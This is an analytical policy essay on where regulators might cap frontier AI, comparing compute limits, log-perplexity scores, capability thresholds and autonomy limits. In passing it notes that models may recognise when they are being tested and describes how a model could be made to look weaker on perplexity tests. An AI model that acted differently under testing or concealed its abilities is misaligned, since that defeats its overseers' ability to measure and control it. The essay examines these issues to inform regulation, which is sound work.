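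Outsiders can't determine whether current models have passed that level. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, a regulator would need access to evidence that it could not publish.

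One measure that did become public should make people wary of staff surveys. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress had only doubled. Either they overestimated the benefit or other parts of the work held them back.

Full automation of AI research is a much higher bar, and developers still argue that their models can't do it. METR thinks Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but is not certain. OpenAI puts Astra below even its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without people but could "in the near future".

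### An early prediction

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at the nonprofit Redwood Research, predicted in early 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", as Transformer reported.

This prediction about what developers could still claim was close. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by June 2025, Google had reported that a Gemini model had passed its early-warning line for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first designated a model High for cyber capability in February 2026. But these were mostly warnings and precautions. OpenAI demonstrated that a model could break hardened software about a year and a half after the prediction, and the arguments that models cannot create new weapons or fully automate research have not failed yet.

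### Four places to put the ceiling

A ceiling where developers can still show inability would now have different effects in different fields.

| Ability | Can developers still show inability? | Has anyone demonstrated it? | What the ceiling would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | No | Yes | Restricting existing models |
| Helping people with basic training make a known weapon | No | No | Restricting existing models |
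| Replacing the experts needed for a new weapon | Yes, with some uncertainty | No | Stopping short |
| Doubling the pace of AI research | No | Disputed | Restricting existing models, including unreleased ones |
| Fully automating AI research | Yes, with some uncertainty | No | Stopping short |

A regulator that applied the rule literally would have to roll back existing models, for cyberattacks at least to those from before February 2026. The restrictions that the US government imposed on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 are a partial precedent. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to 12 June.

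The government later lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that blocked more cyber tasks, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a smaller group of users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. So a government can get a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers. But the new filters left Fable 5's underlying model as capable as before. A company also keeps the trained model after withdrawing it, so a real rollback would have to restrict internal use or require deletion.

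A freeze at today's level would not take away anything that already exists. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but a freeze would also have to cover development. The regulator would first need to decide which models define today's level, because the best ones are not public. METR's findings, for example, covered an internal Anthropic model more advanced than Mythos 5.2.

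A freeze would also let every other developer catch up with the leaders, including developers with worse security. Several companies might then have models that can break hardened software. Above all, a freeze would defeat the original purpose of the ceiling, since the frozen models would be safe only as long as their safeguards held. It might still be worth having to stop the problem growing, but its supporters should defend it for that reason.

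The regulator could instead set a ceiling for each domain. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable 5.2. When the model's filters block a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Users keep the stronger model for everything else. But this only restricts access, and anyone who gets past the filters or steals the model can still use the blocked abilities. To cap the abilities themselves, developers would have to build models that are strong in general but weak at, say, exploiting software. That looks very hard, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. A domain limit can also exclude much legitimate work, since the biology filters already block most research tasks.

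The last option is to cap only the dangerous abilities that developers can still show their models lack, above all fully automated AI research and the design of new weapons. The original argument for a ceiling still works only for these abilities, and nobody would have to withdraw a product. Preventing cyberattacks would still depend on safeguards, and this option may not be available for long. METR found no significant bottleneck that would keep Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. Anthropic has also warned investors that it has failed to notice such accelerations until after they occurred, and might do so again. A regulator relying on this option would have to act on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, because a model with these abilities may already exist by the time the measurements are clear.

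## Could the ceiling be a limit on computing power?

Test scores come too late to stop a developer from starting to build a dangerous model, but a regulator can find out in advance how much computing power (compute) the developer plans to use. Several detailed proposals for a ceiling therefore limit the number of operations used to build a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards a limit on computing power as second best. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capability directly would be ideal, but that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain after it is trained.

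### Why compute is the usual target

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from its plans. Outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips, and very large runs are hard to hide. The largest run known to the research institute Epoch AI produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed and perhaps half that in practice, so a developer would need about 116,000 of them to finish such a run in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

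Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he compares AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and is easy to move across borders.

Compute is only useful as a limit if it indicates ability, and there is decent evidence that it does. Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch AI estimates it from their models' test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close, given that compute differs between models by factors of hundreds. But Epoch AI calibrated the method on models of similar efficiency, and it left out models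 that reason step by step because the relationship between compute and test scores may be different for them.

### A treaty from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers of systems between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to follow rules on matters such as security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, whatever its compute. This would cover a dangerous model built with little compute, though regulators might not recognise it until it was finished.

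The treaty text doesn't derive either number. It calls both imperfect proxies and requires governments to review the ban's threshold at least once a year, since better algorithms will let developers get more capability from less computing power.

Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which was already available in 2023, took about 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 21 times the limit. Read literally, the treaty would have required OpenAI to withdraw and delete it.

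Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in faster 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A company could argue that those operations don't count toward the limit.

### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would allow far more. He proposes limiting the total computation behind a model's output to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed at which a system may run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Companies would have to report to a regulator once they reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. He includes a speed limit because the most capable systems need a lot of compute while running as well as in training. That limit equals about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, and a system running at that rate would perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 116 days.

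Aguirre set the total above that of any model that existed when he wrote, and says a larger or smaller number might prove justified. The caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to stop AI that could cause serious social disruption.

Aguirre would regulate systems below the caps according to their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matches experts at one task but can't do others. He counts GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he proposes that developers need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one property. For a system strong in two, they would register with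 a national authority before training and submit a safety case before release. For a system strong in all three, they would need approval of a safety plan before training and would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if they weren't at fault.

This may work well for sorting systems by the risk of losing control of them, but it works less well for inability arguments, because a human attacker can supply the autonomy a system lacks. Aguirre partly recognises this, suggesting that an expert virology system should face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

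### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 a team at MIRI published a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with three limits:

- From 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers must declare a training run in advance and hand over the code and access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an agreed list.
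- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- Models that already exist may receive at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, without which the numbers would soon lose their meaning.

The draft limits further training because it leaves old models in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many were open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, but the researchers think governments could still prevent people from modifying them heavily.

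### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI wants the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but says nobody knows how much compute that would allow. Researchers have found reliable "scaling laws" that predict a model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting text, from the compute used in pretraining. But that error has no meaning by itself, so a forecaster would also have to link it to test scores, and those scores to real abilities such as automating AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

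MIRI based the 10<sup>24</sup> limit on models people had already trained, not on a calculation of where danger begins. It chose a number somewhat below the leading models whose compute was public. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI didn't consider even the best models of 2025 dangerous in the sense it cares about, but thought they might be close. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to produce stronger models by then.

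MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It acknowledges that its limit is a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave that advantage little weight. It set the threshold for monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

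This is a reasonable way to choose a precautionary number, but the reasoning depends on which danger the limit is meant to prevent. MIRI is trying to prevent superintelligence, while a regulator has to worry about much weaker models if it wants developers to still be able to show that their models lack dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Recent models and existing laws

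A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

A reader commenting on MIRI's post pointed out that existing laws use much higher thresholds than MIRI does. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>, including later fine-tuning. These laws impose duties on developers above the threshold but don't forbid training at any size. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and warned that MIRI's would look extreme by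 comparison.

| Proposal or law | Duties begin at | Ban begins above | Larger models that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Keep the Future Human | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | None when Aguirre wrote |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training | Allowed |
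| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No ban | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No ban | Allowed |

Developers mostly don't disclose how much compute they used to train today's best models. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run should have grown roughly thirteenfold between February 2025 and September 2026, but the largest known run grew only from 4.6×10<sup>26</sup> to 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Either developers stopped making their runs much bigger or they stopped disclosing their size. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 would have been legal under Aguirre's cap.

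### Is a limit of 16 chips too strict?

Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored data centres. Critics have called this limit needlessly strict. At 50% utilisation, 16 chips perform 8×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them about 2,000 years.

On this view, runs of that size haven't caused a catastrophe, so the rule could safely allow about 64 chips. Even if secret research made training ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match a frontier run.

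MIRI replies that the cluster limit has to stop people from breaking the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, not match today's largest runs. The same 16 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four years, or about two with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. MIRI says a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips could reach the same total in six months.

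The reply works if 10<sup>24</sup> is the right limit, and the disagreement is about that number. The critics' evidence, that the largest models haven't caused a catastrophe, is weaker than it looks because companies keep those models behind filters and monitoring. Someone training in secret has no reason to do the same, and an unguarded model of similar ability could still be harmful.

Sixteen chips may even be too many to allow for further training of existing models, because they could reach the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about 73 days if the model fitted in their memory. Anyone with an open-weight model and half a million dollars could therefore exceed that limit in less than three months. Scher and colleagues expect the limit to prevent large modifications, but they don't estimate how much ability 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could add. Post-training has driven much of the recent progress,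 so this limit looks like the weakest of their three numbers.

### How well compute tracks the inability line

Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic added protections as a precaution in 2025, is one rough clue to where on this scale developers began to lose inability arguments. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 1.5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, probably between 5×10<sup>25</sup> and 2×10<sup>26</sup>, but calls the figure speculative.

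If that estimate is about right, Aguirre's cap is roughly seven times too high to ensure that models lack dangerous abilities, even with the methods of 2025. MIRI's cap is about 1/150 of Opus 4's figure, which leaves a wide margin but would also forbid many harmless models. Whether a cap between the two would work depends heavily on the methods developers use.

A single compute threshold can also misclassify models. A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have blocked GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but that assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'.

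Epoch AI also found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, something other than the size of training runs caused the acceleration.

Some of these problems come from how regulators count compute. In "distillation", a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Aguirre would add the large model's compute to the small model's total. Scher and colleagues count only the operations that adjust a model's own parameters, so a small distilled model could stay under their limit. Inspectors would still see its training data and could refuse approval if the run exceeded 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Aguirre's count makes evasion harder, but it requires records of where all the training data came from.

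A cap on each training run also doesn't cover most of the research behind that run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to other work, including experiments that can make the next run more efficient. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Their cap could allow more time to set a ceiling, but it could not replace one, because it would slow progress without setting a level where progress must stop.

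A compute limit also can't be set separately for each dangerous ability. Developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of cyberattacks, but they still argue that their models can't fully automate AI research, and there is no reason to expect both abilities to appear at the same number of FLOP. A limit low enough to preserve the argument about cyberattacks would forbid much work that doesn't threaten the argument about AI research.

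A limit on new training also doesn't restrict models that have already passed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this would need more invasive measures than their draft contains. They wrote before OpenAI showed that Astra could break into hardened software.

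The most radical objection is that dangerous AI might need very little compute. Another reader of MIRI's post thinks someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could realistically police that, and the reader concludes that a plan shouldn't depend on doing so. No public evidence suggests that present methods are nearly that efficient, but if they were, lowering the cap wouldn't help.

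A compute limit is therefore a poor way to locate the point where developers can no longer show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but it can keep them well short of that point if regulators set it low and correct it often. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body test models during monitored runs and pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body's director could also lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

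## Could the ceiling be a limit on measured capability?

Two developers with the same computing power can build models with very different abilities, so a regulator might prefer to limit ability itself. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a way to do this. OpenAI favours a general score that a developer can measure during pretraining, used alongside other tests. Anthropic favours limits tied to capability levels and safety standards. A general score is easier to predict before training, but tests of specific abilities relate more directly to the danger.

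### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. He concludes that the best guide to progress is how well the pretrained model, or base model, predicts text it hasn't seen.

He expects this measure to outlast ordinary tests. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and models had largely saturated the older ones by the time of GPT-4.

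Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on prediction error and other measurements, and to stay within it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. He mainly worries that AI will soon do much of the research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when, after one upgrade, they began solving one after another. He thinks AI could start solving problems in pretraining research just as suddenly, as early as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts those fields would keep up.

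### What the score measures

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

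*N* is the number of tokens, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model assigned to the first one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a short text. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83. The last token, with a probability of only 0.1, contributes more than two-thirds of the total.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so the log-perplexity of 2.3 in this example corresponds to a perplexity of about 10. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

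OpenAI runs the test on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki gives these figures:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
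| A later model | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for cross-entropy loss (another name for log-perplexity). Some people use base 2 instead, including Lambert in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. In base 2, GPT-4's 0.91 would convert to a perplexity of about 1.9.

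Pachocki expects "transformative" abilities in the last window but doesn't know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out that the window is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt. Infobae noted that he didn't name a first limit or a date for one.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman followed with a statement in which OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it with other evaluations to set shared thresholds. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far AI surpasses people in intelligence, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. They gave no number either. The technology news site Diario TI notes that their plan relies on standards agreed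 among companies and gives government no specific role.

Microsoft's score for its own model suggests roughly where an inability ceiling would fall on this scale. According to Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the base version of MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. Suleyman put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was already treating models as High for cyberattacks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers probably stopped being able to show that their models lacked dangerous cyberattack abilities at a score worse than 0.82. A limit near 0.70 would therefore be far too permissive to make that possible again. OpenAI wants to keep models within what people can monitor, which may be well above the level where developers can show inability.

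### Progress that the score misses

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. If a regulator in 2023 had set a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, it would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as GPT-5.5, but might have allowed GPT-5.2, which could reason through much harder problems.

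Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its log-perplexity. He argues that log-perplexity may still be a fair measure of potential, because GPT-4's base model already had much of the ability that developers took years to draw out. A regulator that wanted an inability ceiling would therefore need a margin wide enough to allow for years of better post-training.

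Some of the flat stretch may be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact explains the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

One possible cause is a change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, with about 100,000 possible tokens, while GPT-4o used o200k, with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its later base models improved more than the graph suggests.

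Another problem is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so the floor is above zero. Pachocki warns that a small improvement near the floor could mean a large gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 48% of the avoidable error, and a smaller fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. If the floor is 0.30, the same two steps would remove 25% and 17%. A regulator that spaced successive limits evenly could therefore allow far larger jumps in ability than it intended.

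### Comparing models from different developers

A shared limit has to mean the same thing for every developer, but log-perplexity depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two developers test their models on the same million bytes of code, where a byte is roughly one character. Developer A's tokens average four bytes, so the code contains 250,000 of them. Developer B's average three bytes, so it contains about 333,000. Both models predict the code equally well, and each model's negative logarithms add up to 200,000. But A's log-perplexity is 200,000 / 250,000 = 0.80, while B's is 0.60. Under a limit of 0.70, B would have to stop and A could continue.

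Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (sum of negative logarithms) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score about 0.289 bits per byte. If B's model had a log-perplexity of 0.65, it would score about 0.313, making it the worse predictor, but it would still rank ahead of A's model on log-perplexity.

Suleyman suggests using bits per byte to compare models from different companies. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the private test set. Suleyman calls this a special case.

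A binding limit would also reverse developers' incentives. They normally want a low score, but near the ceiling they would want a high one, so that the model looked weaker. Lambert notes that anyone can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size. Developers could raise it the same way. If its tokens averaged five bytes, the model in the example above would score 1.00, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's published figure.

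Measuring in bits per byte would stop that trick, but not others. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose there are only two tokens to choose from each time. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in eight cases out of ten and 0.1 in the other two, so its log-perplexity is 0.54. Another gives the correct token 0.55 every time. Its first choice is always right, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.60. A developer could therefore make a model look weaker by flattening its probabilities without changing its first choices. Inspectors could largely correct for this by running the test themselves and adjusting the model's overall confidence before scoring it.

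The choice of test data is harder to fix. Developers train on different mixtures of data, and a model that saw little code in pretraining would do badly on OpenAI's test even if its developer planned to teach it programming later. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, criticise reporting one perplexity for a large body of mixed text and instead measure it separately in 546 domains. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want at least one domain made up of biology papers and laboratory procedures, because a score on OpenAI's code is very indirect evidence of a model's ability to help make such weapons. The regulator would also have to keep the test texts secret, since training on them would improve the score without making the model more capable in general.

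### The case for using it anyway

The best argument for perplexity is that it captures improvements a compute limit misses. Suppose one developer reaches a log-perplexity of 0.76 with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and another reaches it with a tenth of that by using better algorithms. A cap of 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would stop only the first, while a limit on perplexity would treat them alike. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity may not be exactly the right metric but is much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Among smaller models, perplexity has also predicted performance on multiple-choice tasks better than model size or training compute.

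Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for many possible limits and wants other companies to publish their scores. Mowshowitz thinks the scores would be useful even if outsiders couldn't compare companies, because they could still see how fast each company's models were improving. He wants Anthropic to publish its figures or propose a better metric, though he concedes that US securities law may make publication difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market listing ends.

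These arguments support using the score to track progress more than using it to find the inability line, which requires knowing which abilities appear at which score. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted the scores at which the abilities in his table appeared. Mowshowitz also questions whether the improvement in log-perplexity caused the sudden success in mathematics, since models were improving in many ways at once. A regulator that had set a limit at 0.80 without seeing the models beyond it would have had no good way of knowing what it had prevented.

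### Amodei's fifth principle

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation covering frontier AI companies. Under the fifth principle, as Diario TI summarises it, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency with the right expertise would set the thresholds. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power but does not say what the thresholds should be. He also welcomes OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

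If the agency based its thresholds on dangerous-capability tests, it could set a separate one for each danger. It might, for example, set a strict threshold for designing new weapons while allowing a model to improve at ordinary programming. It could also test the model after post-training, with tools and step-by-step reasoning, and so measure much of the capability that a base model's log-perplexity misses. But it would face the usual problems with such tests, including failure to draw out a model's full abilities, a pass mark that is hard to justify, and models that recognise when they are being tested.

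The fifth principle wouldn't by itself keep models below the level where developers can show they lack dangerous abilities. A developer whose model could break into hardened software might still get permission to continue if its safeguards met the agency's standard. To keep models below that level, the agency would have to set the threshold where low test scores stop being convincing and then rule that no existing safeguards were good enough to go further, which Amodei has not asked for.

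How long the agency could hold up frontier development therefore depends heavily on how strict the safety standard is. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as committed to the view that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If that view is right, the agency might block a model for a few months while its developer fixed specific problems. Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. An agency that shared his view could use the same legal power to stop frontier training for years.

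### Predicting ability before training

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes. An agency's decisions to block training on grounds of capability can therefore be only as good as its forecasts. Amodei's first principle would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model, which would at least provide an occasion to forecast its capabilities.

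Scaling laws make log-perplexity fairly easy to forecast. The avoidable part of the error usually shrinks by a steady proportion as compute increases, so developers can estimate a large run from several small ones. Suppose the unavoidable part is 0.50, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP scores 0.88, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the avoidable part. The forecast is then 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.80, for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about 0.74 for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the regulator forbade log-perplexity below 0.78, it would approve the 10<sup>26</sup> run and refuse the 10<sup>27</sup> run. If the developer found a better algorithm, new small runs could reveal the improvement before the large run began, provided the developer reported them.

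Inferring ability from log-perplexity is much harder. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a 2023 attempt called the Direct Approach, which estimated how long a model could imitate human writing before an ideal judge noticed. The judge compares how likely each token is to have come from a person or from the model, and gains evidence at a rate set by the model's avoidable error. With an avoidable error of 0.1 per token, the judge would need about 46 tokens on average to go from even odds to 100 to 1 that a model wrote the text. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the model would have to reduce that error to roughly 0.0005.

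Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to produce human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models began producing important mathematics at a tiny fraction of that cost. Liu's estimate could still be right, because a model can solve a problem without matching the statistics of human prose. But a regulator that treated it as a forecast of when AI could do useful research would have set its limit far too high.

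Forecasts of dangerous abilities must also account for sudden jumps, like those on the 32-step attack range, where success depends heavily on reliability at each step. The agency would do better to forecast success at each step and use those forecasts to calculate the chance of completing the whole attack. This requires knowing the steps, which is feasible for a simulated network but much harder for the design of a new weapon.

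Inspectors can correct a bad forecast by testing the model during training. They can measure log-perplexity continuously with little computation, even if the unfinished model can't yet follow instructions. In the example above, the second half of the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would improve the score by only about 0.02, so the agency would have time to react if the score began to improve faster than predicted. It may have less time in a real run, since developers often change the training settings near the end in ways that reduce the error quickly.

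Dangerous-capability tests need more work at this stage. A base model may perform badly only because nobody has trained it to use tools or reason through a task. The developer would have to pause training at agreed scores, post-train a copy of the unfinished model as well as it could, and let the agency test that copy before continuing. It would also have to guard the copy as closely as a finished model. The first pause should come early enough for the copy to be below the ceiling, because stopping the run would not remove abilities the model already had.

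## Could the ceiling be a limit on autonomy?

A regulator could limit what a model may do without a person involved, while leaving its knowledge and skill uncapped. The rule might cap how long the model can run before someone checks its work, restrict its access to tools and networks, or bar it from research on its successor. People could still ask it hard questions about software, but it couldn't act on the answers for days unsupervised.

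Much of AI's value doesn't depend on autonomy. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends limiting abilities that pose major risks, such as superintelligent agents with broad real-world powers, while permitting generally beneficial ones, such as cancer screening. But its examples of risky abilities also include giving instructions for making bioweapons. A limit on autonomy wouldn't reduce that danger, because a person carries out the instructions.

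### A different safety claim

An inability argument has to hold even if every restriction is removed. Under a limit on autonomy, the developer claims only that the model could not cause unacceptable harm when run as permitted. Suppose a model is capable of attacking a company's network but has no internet connection. It can't carry out the attack as long as the isolation works, nobody steals the model and nobody copies its code to a connected computer. The argument depends on security and staff, so it is a control argument.

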